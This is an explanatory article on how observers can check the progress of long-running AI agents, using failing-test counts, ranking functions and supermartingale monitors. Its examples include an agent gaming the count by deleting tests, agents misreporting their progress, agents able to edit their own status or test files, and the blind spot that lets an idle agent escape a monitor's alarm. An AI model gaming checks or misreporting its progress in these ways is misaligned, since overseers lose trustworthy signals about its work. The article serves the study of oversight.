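# Externally checkable progress signals for multi-step AI agents

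## What it means for an agent's progress to be checkable from outside

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result, and continuing until something stops it. An action may be a command in a terminal, an edit to a file, a search, or a call to an online service. The loop can run for hours, sometimes weeks, and for most of that time there is no finished product to judge. One way to check progress in the meantime is to track a number that should fall as the work gets done, such as the number of tests a program still fails. Whether a falling number shows that the agent is nearing its goal depends on where the number comes from and what it doesn't measure.

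### Agents, states and verifiers

For example, an agent might be given a repository (a folder of program code) with 200 automated tests. Each test runs a piece of the program and either passes or fails, and 40 fail at the start. The agent must make all 200 pass within 300 steps, where a step is one turn of the loop. An observer sees the number of failing tests after each step.

The state is everything in the agent's environment that bears on the task at a given moment, which here means the program's files, the tests and the installed libraries. A run's trajectory is its sequence of states and actions. What an agent writes during a run is distinct from the state it leaves behind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

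The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the loop, supplies the tools and ends the run. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual limits that a harness imposes, including a maximum number of turns, a timeout and a budget. Some harnesses have no such limits. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a script of a few lines that endlessly starts a new session of the model whenever the last one ends.

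A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects a piece of work by inspecting it or the state. Each of the 200 tests is a small verifier, and the whole suite is a larger one that accepts only when every test passes. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, works similarly. Anthropic explains that a repair counts only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines tasks of this type as an environment, an objective, a verifier for single items, a target count N and a budget B of interactions. A run is complete once the verifier has accepted at least N distinct items. For the repository, N is 200 and B is 300.

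### Why a verdict at the end is too little

The obvious way to judge an agent is to run the verifier once, when the agent stops. This does little harm on a two-minute task, but on a long run the verdict comes only after somebody has paid for the whole run. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks in a computer terminal, and the average run took 239 turns, 88.9 minutes and about $10.80. Carlini's project used 16 agents over two weeks and cost just under $20,000.

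A pass-or-fail grade also doesn't show how much of the task a failed attempt completed. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off all the other alarms. One attempt reads the list of alarms, changes nothing and declares the job complete. Another moves the wake-up alarm and switches off the one labelled "Gym", but leaves "Work" on. Both attempts get the same failing grade.

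The results of Li and colleagues show how much a pass-or-fail grade can hide. Their grader divides each task into subtasks and awards partial credit between 0 and 1. Of 782 runs, 50 reached the pass mark of 0.95, and 241 scored below 0.05, having done almost nothing. The other 491 fell in between, including 90 that scored at least 0.75. Pass-or-fail grading would have treated all 732 runs below the pass mark the same. *AgentBoard* (2024) had already objected that success rates treat a nearly complete task and a minimal attempt as equivalent failures, and proposed reporting a "progress rate" alongside them.

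Partial credit gives a finer result than pass or fail, but the grader that Li and colleagues built still runs only once, at the end of a run. Measuring progress earlier requires running the checks on intermediate states. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) argues for repeated checkpoints because they reveal whether progress continues, stalls or is lost. Ma and colleagues rerun a task's acceptance checks after every turn during training, and they conclude that "progress is as verifiable as the outcome". This is true of the number of checks passed, since anyone with the state and the checks can repeat the count. But rerunning the checks cannot establish whether an agent that passes more of them is nearer to the goal.

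### Progress, activity and ability

A progress measure is a number, computed during a run, that is meant to say how much work remains. It is convenient to let it fall towards an end value, usually zero. If a task has K checks, the measure after step t is

V(t) = K − (number of checks that pass in the state after step t).

In the repository, V starts at 40. A score that rises with progress is easy to convert into a measure of what is left. Ma and colleagues record the fraction of checks passed, so subtracting it from one gives the fraction remaining. Cai and colleagues count accepted items, so subtracting that count from the total, N, gives the number remaining.

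Ma and colleagues describe how a measure that depends only on the current state behaves. An action that only looks something up leaves it unchanged. An edit lowers it only if more checks pass afterwards, and a bad edit can raise it again by breaking what already worked. The progress rate in *AgentBoard*, by contrast, keeps the highest score reached so far, so it doesn't show later damage. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a review of agents that operate websites, records each loss of a verified subgoal as a regression. An observer needs to know whether a measure reflects the current state or the best score so far.

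An observer can use records of activity, such as steps taken, files edited, or tokens used (the fragments of text in which models read and write), to measure how much of the budget is gone, but not how much work is left. Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, used agents to translate Bun, a system for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and Sumner notes that none of the code worked at that point. Most of the test suite began to pass some days later, so the early lines were not wasted, but counting them could not have shown this. Spending is also a poor guide to progress. In the trials by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 averaged 302 turns and $25.77 a task and solved one of the 46 tasks, while Grok 4.5 averaged 197 turns and $10.95 and solved 13.

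An agent's activity can even grow without limit while it makes no progress. Hou and colleagues searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling models or tools with no effective bound, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. In one, the program calls the model again as long as the model returns web search requests, and adds each exchange to a growing message history. Agents can also repeat work. In one setup that Cai and colleagues tested, agents had to collect a set number of items from a code repository, and submitting the same item twice brought them no closer to the target. That setup had a duplicate-submission rate of 0.663 and succeeded on 16.7% of tasks.

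Scores of general ability describe a model's performance across many tasks, not its progress in a particular run. The research organisation METR, for example, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a fixed rate of success. This estimate may inform a guess about a run before it begins, but it does not change if the agent breaks the build at step 150.

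### From a falling number to a claim about progress

When the number falls, an observer would like to infer that the agent is getting closer to its goal. The observer can rely on this inference for the whole run, until the goal is met, only if four conditions hold.

1. The number falls far enough to reach its end value within the budget. Failure: the agent repairs one test every ten steps, and 10 tests still fail when the 300 steps run out.
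2. At the end value, the goal is met. Failure: all 200 tests pass, but the user wanted the program to stop losing data, and no test looks for lost data.
3. A fall means that less work remains. Failure: the agent repairs 35 tests by building on an old library that the last 5 cannot use, and must now redo the 35.
4. The reading does not depend on the agent's word or lie within its power to alter. Failure: the observer takes the count from a status file that the agent itself writes.

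Agents often fail by running out of budget. Li and colleagues sorted 660 unsolved runs by how they ended, and 518 of them hit the 90-minute limit with the agent still working. These runs were mostly far from done, with each model's average credit between 0.10 and 0.35. The grader ran only at the end, so the figures don't show whether the remaining work was still shrinking at minute 89 or had stopped an hour earlier. Theorists of computer programs address part of this problem with a ranking function, a measure that provably falls at every step and cannot fall forever, but a count of failing tests comes with no such proof.

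Whether zero means success depends on how good the checks are. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and feedback, because the verifier has to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". He also warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. Li and colleagues hid most of their checks from the agents and found 14 runs in which an agent stopped on its own with at least 0.75 of the credit while hidden checks still failed.

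Saying that an agent is "getting closer" requires only that a lower count means less work left. Forecasts also require the count to fall in proportion to the work, so that 4 failing tests represent a tenth of the work that 40 did. There is good reason to doubt that it does. *IDE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports a task that three models never solved, although they passed 91.7% of its tests in each of five attempts. It attributes this to the last few tests, which can demand a disproportionate amount of effort. Carlini ran into a similar problem on a larger scale. After his agents reached a 99% pass rate on a test suite, they moved on to compiling smaller programs, with each agent taking a different one. All 16 then got stuck on the Linux kernel. The kernel is a single entry on a list of things to compile, but it was one giant task on which every agent hit the same bug and overwrote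 the others' fixes.

An observer who asks an agent how far it has got may get a wrong answer. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) compared models' reports with the environment's own records and found that models often misstate the stage of a task while work is under way. A written list is safer than a passing remark, but not safe by itself. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, a summary of one of Anthropic's designs, describes a first agent that writes a list of more than 200 features for a program and marks every one as failing. Later agents work through the list under strict instructions not to remove or edit tests. The count of failing features is then a progress measure much like the one in the repository, but an agent could still disobey the instructions and edit the file.

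### Three runs, one count

Suppose that three agents attempt the repository task, and that the observer writes down the failing count every 50 steps.

| Run | Start | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady repair | 40 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Long plateau | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Deleted tests | 40 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 | 5 | 0 |

In the steady run, the agent repairs one test every seven steps and reaches zero failures at step 280. In the plateau run, all 40 failures come from one faulty module. The agent spends 259 steps tracing the fault and writing a replacement, then installs it at step 260, and every test passes. In the last run, the agent repairs nothing and deletes a failing test every seven steps. This is clearly gaming, which means lowering the measure in a way that does not serve the goal.

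While the count of failing tests is above zero and the tests are reliable, the task is unfinished, whatever the agent claims. An observer can also compare the count with the remaining budget. At step 150 of the steady run, 19 tests still fail and 150 steps remain, so the agent needs to make one repair about every eight steps, and so far it has made one every seven. This justifies only mild optimism, because the last 5 tests may be the hard ones.

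The same arithmetic is misleading in the plateau run. At step 200 the agent needs 40 repairs in 100 steps and has made none in 200. An observer who stops any run that is this far behind would end this one 60 steps before it succeeds. But the agent was getting work done throughout, since the replacement module was growing. Even if a fall in the count means that less work remains, the remaining work can also shrink while the count stays the same. Up to step 259, an agent that spent every step rereading one file would have produced the same readings.

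The steady run and the run with deleted tests have the same readings at every step, so no analysis of those readings can tell them apart. Counting passing tests would distinguish them, because the steady run ends with 200 and the other with 160. Another option is to keep a copy of the original 200 tests where the agent cannot reach it, and count any missing test as a failure. On that copy, the deleting agent's failure count stays at 40 throughout. The agent that is about to succeed also has a count of 40 until step 260, so this measurement cannot distinguish those two agents before then.

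## What a steadily falling quantity proves

Nothing guarantees that a count of failing tests will keep falling, but such guarantees exist for ordinary computer programs. Alan Turing described the method in "Checking a large routine", a talk he gave in Cambridge in June 1949. Leroy (2021) reproduces the text in *How can we reason about software?*. Turing wanted to make it practical for one person to check a program that another had written. His example computes the factorial of n (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n) on a machine that can add but not multiply. The programmer writes down what should be true of the machine's memory at marked points, and the checker verifies these assertions one at a time. The checker must also confirm that the program ends, so the programmer supplies a quantity "which is asserted to decrease continually and vanish when the machine stops".

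Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, developed a general version of the method. He drew a program as a flowchart, attached a formula to each connection between commands, and required every command to lower the formula's value. This method can show that every run of a program stops, including very long runs, by checking each command separately.

### Ranking functions and well-founded orders

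Suppose that a process moves from state to state, and write s → s′ when a single step can lead from s to s′. A ranking function gives every state s a value V(s) such that

V(s) > V(s′) whenever s → s′,

where the values come from an ordered set with no infinite descending sequence. Mathematicians call such an order well-founded. This is essentially the definition that Ben-Amram (2010) uses in *Size-Change Termination, Monotonicity Constraints and Ranking Functions*. The whole numbers from zero upwards are the most familiar example.

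A process with a whole-number ranking function must stop. If the function's value V starts at n and each step lowers it by at least 1, then V is at most n − k after k steps. V cannot go below zero, so the process takes at most n steps. For other well-founded orders, Manna and Waldinger give the usual argument by contradiction. An endless run would produce an endless decreasing sequence of values, which a well-founded order does not contain.

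Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest whole number that divides two given numbers, shows the proof at work. It replaces the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder when a is divided by b. When the second number reaches zero, the first is the answer. Starting from 252 and 105, the run is

(252, 105) → (105, 42) → (42, 21) → (21, 0).

The answer is 21. The second number is a ranking function because a remainder is never negative and is smaller than the divisor. This proves that the run can take at most 105 steps, and it takes three. The readings 105, 42, 21 and 0 fall at every step, but not in proportion to the steps remaining, which are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

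A quantity can also fall at every step and never go below zero while the process runs forever, as in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The proof fails here because the falls have no minimum size. If every step lowered V by at least a fixed amount d, a process starting at V₀ could take at most V₀/d steps. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* that the usual order is not well-founded on fractions or real numbers, although it is on any finite set of them. An unrestricted estimate of the percentage remaining can therefore fall forever, but the fraction of 200 tests that still fail cannot, because it can take only 201 values.

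Sometimes rounding solves the problem. *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026) discusses a function that keeps replacing (a, b) with (3a, 2b) as long as a is positive and smaller than b. Each step multiplies the ratio b/a by 2/3, so the drops shrink, as in the halving sequence. But the function stops once the ratio is 1 or less, so each step lowers the ratio by more than 1/3. Multiplying the ratio by 3 and rounding down therefore gives a whole number that falls by at least 1 each time. From (2, 9), the values are 13, 9, 6 and 4, and then the function stops. The language model gpt-oss-120b found this measure, though it solved the problem in only two of twenty attempts.

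### When one count may rise

A single number is often an awkward measure for a program with stages or nested loops. Floyd suggested using lists of numbers in lexicographic (dictionary) order, where the first entries decide which list is larger and the second entries matter only if the first are equal. So (2, 3) is larger than (2, 1), and (2, 1) is larger than (1, 50). The second entry may rise from 1 to 50 because the first has fallen. If the entries are whole numbers from zero upwards, the first can fall only finitely many times, and the second can fall only finitely many times between those falls, so the process must end.

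Li, Hu and colleagues give a short loop with a simple measure of this kind. While x is above zero, the loop subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. The table shows the loop's steps starting from x = 5 and y = −2.

| Step | x | y | Lexicographic pair | (1 − y)² + 2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −2 | (3, 5) | 19 |
| 1 | 7 | −1 | (2, 7) | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | (1, 8) | 17 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | (0, 8) | 16 |
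| 4 | 7 | 2 | (0, 7) | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | (0, 5) | 14 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | (0, 2) | 13 |
| 7 | −2 | 5 | loop has ended | 12 |

The loop ends when x is no longer positive, but x rises for two steps and stays level for one before it begins to fall. The pair falls throughout. Its first entry is 1 − y until y becomes positive and zero after that, and its second entry is x. The last column adapts a measure that Medley and Manolios give for nearly the same loop, with the sign of y reversed. The adapted measure falls by exactly 1 at every step from any starting values. Li, Hu and colleagues prove that no formula of the simpler form ax + by + c would work. An observer could easily watch this loop for some time without guessing either measure.

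A lexicographic measure may prove that a process ends without limiting how long it takes. From (1, 0), the next value could be (0, 1,000,000), or any other pair that begins with zero. Turing gave both a lexicographic measure for his factorial program and a version that combines its parts into one whole number:

2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k.

Here r and s count the turns of the outer and inner loops, and k marks the current place in the program. When the outer loop advances, the first term drops by 2⁸⁰, while the second rises by 2⁴⁰ and the last by 4. Turing pointed out that a decreasing quantity can also serve as an upper limit on the running time. This limit is far too loose to help with a budget, since 2⁸⁰ steps would take about 38 billion years at a million steps a second.

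### Stopping and succeeding

Suppose a programmer implementing Euclid's algorithm mistakenly replaces (a, b) with (b, b − 1) at each step. The second number still falls every time, so the same ranking function still proves that the program stops. But starting from 252 and 105, the program takes 105 steps and returns 1 instead of 21.

The correct version gives the right answer for a separate reason. Replacing a with the remainder never changes which numbers divide both members of the pair, so the answer stays the same at every step until the pair consists of the answer and zero. An invariant is the programmer's term for a fact that every step preserves. Wiedijk, in *A large routine*, observes that Turing's 1949 paper already used invariants to show that the result is right and a decreasing quantity to show that the program stops. Manna and Waldinger call a program totally correct if it terminates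 and satisfies its output specification.

A step limit guarantees that a run will end, but not that the agent will make progress. If the harness ends every run after B steps, then B − t, the number of steps left after step t, is a ranking function, because it is a whole number that falls by exactly 1 at each step, and the run ends when it reaches zero. In the repository example, it would fall from 300 to 0 in the same way whether the agent repaired the program or reread a single file.

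### Where step limits are missing

Some agent software lacks even this guarantee. Hou and colleagues found the 68 unbounded loops in their July 2026 study with IAL-Scan, which reads an agent project's source code without running it. IAL-Scan translates the code into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, saved data and limits, including loops that a framework (a library of ready-made parts for agents) creates behind the scenes. It then looks for cycles that could keep calling models or tools, or keep adding to the saved data, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.

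This search produced 340 candidates. A language model, GPT-5.5, narrowed them to 74, which two of the researchers reviewed independently. They rejected 6, which had limits that were hard to see in the code, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

Most common frameworks offer step limits. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for instance, raises an error when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns. But developers may leave the limit out or attach it to the wrong loop. A ten-turn limit on a helper agent does not bound the whole run if an outer loop can keep calling the helper. In lexicographic terms, the helper's remaining turns are the second entry, which falls and then resets with each new call, but no first entry falls at each reset.

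Of the 68 cases, 17 came from unlimited retries, 16 from unlimited tool calls, and 14 from agent conversations with no limit on turns. In 26 cases, the decision to stop depended on the model's own output. For example, an assistant published by NVIDIA calls the model again whenever its reply is empty, adding a prompt for a real answer.

The researchers confirmed by reading code that these loops could run forever, but they did not observe any endless runs. The total is probably too low, because the tool covers only Python projects built on eight frameworks, and the researchers found 7 cases it missed. They also excluded loops that make no progress for reasons the source code doesn't reveal. A project that passes their check may therefore still contain an agent that uses up its budget without making progress.

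### Hard to find, easier to check

No program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. This is the halting problem, and it means that no general method can find a ranking function whenever one exists. Checking a proposed function is often much easier. For the loop in the table, one step changes (1 − y)² + 2x into y² + 2(x − y). Expanding both shows that the second is 1 less than the first. Anyone can check this without knowing who proposed the formula or how they found it. Ben-Amram describes a ranking function whose descent is "(relatively) easy to verify" as a useful certificate of termination.

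This suits language models, which produce plausible ideas but also make mistakes. In *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) present LOOPY, a tool that has models guess ranking functions for C programs and passes the guesses to an existing proof checker. Li, Hu and colleagues have since built RAINFALL, which sends detailed reasons for a rejection back to the model. RAINFALL marks four places in a program where the model may insert code. The inserted code records the measure before and after each pass through the loop and asserts that it has fallen, that it was not negative, and that the loop ends once it becomes negative.

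RAINFALL checks each proposal in stages. It first compares the original program with the model's version to make sure nothing else has changed, then confirms that no required assertion is missing. Finally, UAutomizer, an established verification tool, tries to prove that the assertions hold on every possible run.

The loop in the table shows why these checks are necessary. Li, Hu and colleagues describe a proposal in which the model replaced "subtract y from x" with "subtract 1 from x". x then falls at every step, and the proof is valid, but for a different program. Another proposal omitted the requirement that the second part of the measure fall, so a loop that never ends could have satisfied it. A third used a slightly wrong formula, and UAutomizer found a counterexample that starts from x = 1 and y = 1. The model produced a correct measure after that counterexample was added to its instructions.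 On a set of 170 programs, the three checks found 3, 16 and 5 errors respectively.

RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 test programs, using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It had 302 proofs after the model's first attempt and 321 after one round of corrections. LOOPY proved 314 with the same model, and PROTON, which won the termination category of a 2026 software verification competition, proved 311. Combining RAINFALL with PROTON brought the total to 346. On the set of 170 programs, the number proved varied by model, from 138 with Qwen-Plus to 163 with GPT-5.5.

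These are good results on small problems. Every program in the test terminates and contains a single loop, and some appear in both of the collections that make up the 358. The collections are public, so the models may have seen the programs in training. That could inflate the number of proofs found, but a sound checker would still reject a false proof.

*LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification*, an ICML 2026 paper, presents LIFT, a system in which the model suggests an upper limit on how many times a loop can run and a formal checker tests the suggestion. Such a limit is easier to get right than a ranking function, because a limit that is too high is still valid, whereas a small error in a ranking function can ruin the proof. The paper reports proofs for 152 of 171 programs. When Li, Hu and colleagues ran LIFT with their own choice of model and limits on time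 and queries, it proved 140 of 170.

Medley and Manolios combined language models with ACL2s, a theorem prover that accepts a function only after a proof that it terminates. To test the models on unfamiliar problems, they joined pairs of functions with a switch that selects which one runs. Adding the two functions' measures gives a valid measure for the combination. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, often missed this even when it could handle each function separately, and explaining the construction in the prompt did not improve results much. The researchers therefore had ACL2s split each problem into its separate loops, asked the model for a measure for each loop, and let ACL2s assemble the proof. This solved 39% more problems than the model alone and more than three times as many as ACL2s alone. The gain may be smaller on ordinary programs, because splitting the test problems reverses how they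 were made.

Checking can also be slow or inconclusive. RAINFALL failed on 9 of the 170 programs in one collection. For 5 of these, the model had proposed measures that UAutomizer could not confirm or reject within 60 seconds. Given 10 minutes, it verified 3 of the 5. When RAINFALL finds no proof, it returns "Unknown", which is not evidence that the program runs forever.

### What is missing for an agent

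All of these checkers work from a program's text, which determines every step the program can take. Nobody has an equivalent description of a language-model agent working on the open internet. Its next action depends on a model with billions of parameters and usually on a random choice among possible outputs. The result of that action may depend on websites, other people's edits and services that fail without warning. A language model could still propose a ranking function for such an agent, but a checker would have no complete list of possible steps to test it against.

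An observer usually has a record of one run. If the number of failing tests has fallen from 40 to 5 without ever rising, the record shows that the steps so far lowered the count. The next edit could still break 20 tests, or the agent might never repair the last 5. A ranking function would rule out both possibilities because it covers every step the process could take from every state it could reach.

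For any deterministic process that ends, the number of steps remaining is a suitable measure, and Floyd called it the most obvious choice. It falls by 1 at each step and reaches zero at the end. But the only general way to calculate it is to run the process and count. Knowing that an agent repairing a program has 140 steps left would require knowing which repairs will work and how long each will take, which is a large part of the task. If the agent's actions involve chance, the same state may be 50 steps from the end in one run and 500 in another, so a measure can at best be required to fall on average.

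## Quantities that fall on average rather than at every step

In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to show that a moving system will settle down, without calculating its exact path. A Lyapunov function gives every state a number that is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere, and that never rises as the system moves. For a pendulum with friction, total energy is a Lyapunov function. The pendulum's height goes up and down with each swing, but its energy never increases, so a pendulum that starts near its resting point stays near it.

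Energy is not a ranking function, because it can shrink by ever smaller amounts, like the halving sequence. We can use it to show that the pendulum stays close to rest, but not to find a time by which it comes to rest. Requiring that a quantity never rise is also too strict for a process that involves chance. A coding agent that usually repairs tests will sometimes break one, and a single rise would disqualify the count of failing tests. Mathematicians therefore apply the requirement to the expected value, the average over everything that could happen next, instead of to each individual step.

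### From an expected fall to an expected time

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its current value. *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016) defines a ranking supermartingale as one that also falls by at least a fixed amount ε on average until the process first reaches its target. If Vₙ is the value after n steps, the condition is

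E[Vₙ₊₁ | history up to step n] ≤ Vₙ − ε at every step before the target.

The value must also have a finite average and a lower limit, as *Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs through Positivstellensatz's* (2016) specifies. Suppose that the lower limit is zero, and let T be the number of steps to the target. Then

E[T] ≤ V₀/ε.

*Supermartingales, Ranking Functions and Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (2021) gives this result and also states that the process reaches its target with probability 1. The reasoning is the same as for a ranking function that falls by at least a fixed amount at every step, but applied to the expected value.

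Suppose the agent in the repository example provably lowers the failing count by at least 0.2 per step on average. Starting from 40 failures, it would need at most 200 steps on average, even if some edits broke ten tests at once. That still does not guarantee success within a budget of 300 steps. Because the number of steps is never negative, Markov's inequality limits the chance of reaching 300 to at most 2 in 3, which still allows most runs to exceed the budget. Some certificates also limit how far the running time can stray from its average. *Algorithmic Analysis of Qualitative and Quantitative Termination Problems for Affine Probabilistic Programs* (2015) uses linear ranking supermartingales to do this.

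The minimum fall matters here too. A gambler who starts with one coin and bets one coin on each fair toss eventually goes broke with probability 1, but the expected number of tosses is infinite.

The quantity must also fall on average from every state before the target, which is a much stronger condition than falling on average across runs. Suppose that half of all agents repair one test every two steps and the other half repair nothing. The average number of failing tests at first falls by 0.25 per step, but half the agents never finish. An observer cannot tell from this average which kind of agent they are watching.

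### A robot on a hill

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, illustrate the condition with a robot that starts at distance 10 from the centre of its target and stops at distance 1. Each step moves it forwards by 0.01 or makes it slip back by the same amount. On flat ground it slips a quarter of the time, so the expected change in distance is

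¾ × (−0.01) + ¼ × 0.01 = −0.005.

The robot has 9 units to cover and advances 0.005 units per step on average, so it takes 9/0.005 = 1,800 steps on average. The remaining distance is a ranking supermartingale, although it rises at one step in four.

The robot then meets a slope between positions 7 and 3, steepest at position 5. The chance of slipping at position x becomes ¼ + a·b(x), where b(x) rises evenly from 0 at the edges of the slope to 1 at its middle, and a sets how slippery the slope is. The expected change per step is now

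−0.005 + 0.02·a·b(x).

For any positive a, the guarantee of an expected fall of 0.005 no longer holds, but the quantity is expected to rise only where a·b(x) is greater than ¼.

| a | Chance of slipping at position 5 | Expected change at position 5 | Where the distance rises on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | −0.005 | nowhere |
| 0.2 | 45% | −0.001 | nowhere |
| 0.5 | 75% | +0.005 | between 4 and 6 |
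| 0.75 | 100% | +0.010 | between about 3.67 and 6.33 |

With a = 0.2, the original certificate is false, but a weaker one holds: the distance still falls by at least 0.001 per step on average, so the robot needs at most 9,000 steps on average. With a = 0.5, the robot approaches position 6 and then stays near it, because the slope pushes it back whenever it gets closer. It could still get across, but the standard formula for random walks gives an average wait of more than 10⁴⁰ steps. With a = 0.75, it always slips at position 5 and can never pass.

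An observer would see none of this in the first 600 or so steps. The robot is crossing flat ground, and its distance falls from 10 to 7 on schedule whether or not the slope ahead is passable.

### Testing the certificate during a run

A supermartingale certificate consists of a function of the state and a limit on the function's expected change at each step, such as an expected fall of at least 0.005. Engineers usually prove that a certificate holds in a mathematical model of the system, but the real system may behave differently. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore built a monitor that watches a single run and raises an alarm when the evidence against the certificate is strong enough. In a system without randomness, one forbidden rise would disprove the certificate. But the robot slips on a quarter of its steps even when its certificate is true, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence.

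It first turns each observed change into a score:

score = (observed change − allowed change) / scale.

Before each step, the monitor fixes a scale large enough that the score cannot fall below −1. If the certificate holds, the expected score is never positive. For the robot, the allowed change is −0.005 and the scale is 0.02, so a forward step scores −¼ and a slip scores +¾. On flat ground, the scores average exactly zero.

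The monitor then bets on the next score. It starts with one unit of imaginary wealth and chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1 before each step. After the step, it multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ × score. With a stake of ½, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. On flat ground the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. When a = 0.5 and the robot is hovering near position 6, it slips about half the time, and the wealth typically grows by nearly 10% a step, which would take it from 1 to 20 in a little over 30 steps.

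The user chooses a tolerable chance δ of a false alarm, and the monitor raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05. By Ville's inequality, if a quantity is never negative, starts at 1 and never rises in expectation, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If the monitor stopped betting as soon as its wealth reached 20, its average final wealth would be at most 1, because no bet was favourable. If it reached 20 with probability p, that average would be at least 20p, because wealth cannot be negative. Hence p is at most 1/20. This bound covers the entire run, however long, so the observer can check after every step without increasing the chance of a false alarm.

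With a fixed stake of ½, typical losses over the 600 steps of flat ground would reduce the monitor's wealth to a few millionths of a unit, leaving it almost nothing to bet when the robot reaches the slope. Giacobbe and colleagues address this by basing the stake on past scores and setting it to zero when those scores give no sign of a violation. The monitor also keeps part of its wealth in reserve to open new accounts later. Neither choice affects the false-alarm guarantee, because no way of betting can make money on average while the certificate holds.

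### What the monitor detects and what it misses

Giacobbe and colleagues tested three ways of predicting the next score from past ones. The first gives all retained scores equal weight, the second favours recent scores, and the third favours scores from nearby states. They altered simulated systems after certification and ran each setting 50 times with δ = 0.05. The table shows how many runs ended in an alarm for a building's heating, a set of tanks, and a feedback controller.

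| Change to the system | Observations that violate the certificate (median) | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 24.9% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 37.6% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11.0% | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
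| Controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Giving more weight to scores from nearby states helps when the certificate fails in one region and holds elsewhere, as on the hill, because evidence from the good regions no longer cancels evidence from the bad one. Across all 18 settings of these three systems, this method raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs, compared with 29.7% for equal weights and 28.2% for favoring recent scores. It has no such advantage when a fault depends on time instead of place. In a test with a temporary fault, the only single setting that caught it in at least half the runs used a medium-length memory of recent scores.

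The absence of an alarm does not show that the certificate holds. The controller that lost 5% of its strength violated its certificate at every observation, yet each monitor missed the violation in more than half the runs. Successful detection can also be slow, with a median delay of 3,043 observations for the building with 8% heating loss and 28,507 for the tanks with the higher burst probability.

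A formula in the paper explains part of this. Suppose that the average score is at least m at every step and that no score exceeds 1. If the monitor has all its initial wealth and stakes m/2 each time, it raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − γ within

(8/m²) × ln(1/(δγ))

observations. With δ and γ both at 0.05, that is about 4,800 observations for m = 0.1 and 480,000 for m = 0.01. A violation one tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to guarantee. No amount of statistical skill helps with states that the system has not yet visited, such as the slope while the robot is still on flat ground.

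An alarm is evidence that the quantity is not falling at the promised rate, but the agent may still reach its goal. The robot with a = 0.2, for example, does not meet that rate but still arrives.

### Why learned controllers are easier than coding agents

Certificates of this kind work well for learned neural-network controllers, such as those that steer a vehicle. A reach-avoid certificate covers both reaching a target and avoiding unsafe states. In a common form, its value is at most 1 at the start and at least 20 in every unsafe state, and it falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step until the system reaches the target. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is then at most 1 in 20, so the controller reaches its target safely at least 95% of the time.

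The proof requires a defined state, usually a short list of numbers such as position and speed, and a model of the dynamics that gives the probabilities of the next state from every current one. A checker then confirms that the quantity falls on average from every state in a region. Giacobbe and colleagues included 16 learned controllers with certificates in their tests and changed the dynamics after certification. When the test was only whether the certificate's value rose on average, the method based on nearby states raised an alarm in 43.1% of runs, compared with about 11% for the other two methods.

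A coding agent provides neither the short list of numbers nor the model. The monitor needs only the certificate's value and a bound on how far that value could fall in one step. But even that bound causes trouble in the repository, because an agent might repair everything in a single step, as in the run with the long plateau. For a count of 40 and a promised fall of 0.2, the monitor would have to use a scale of 39.8 to keep the score from falling below −1. A step with no repairs would then score only 0.2/39.8, or about 0.005. Even if the monitor staked all its wealth every time, it would have about 4.5 units after 300 idle steps, so the agent could use its whole budget doing nothing without causing an alarm.

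If we assumed that no step repairs more than two tests, the scale would shrink to 1.8 and the same monitor could raise an alarm after 29 idle steps. But the agent in the plateau run repairs more than two tests when it installs its replacement module, so the 5% limit on false alarms would not apply to that agent.

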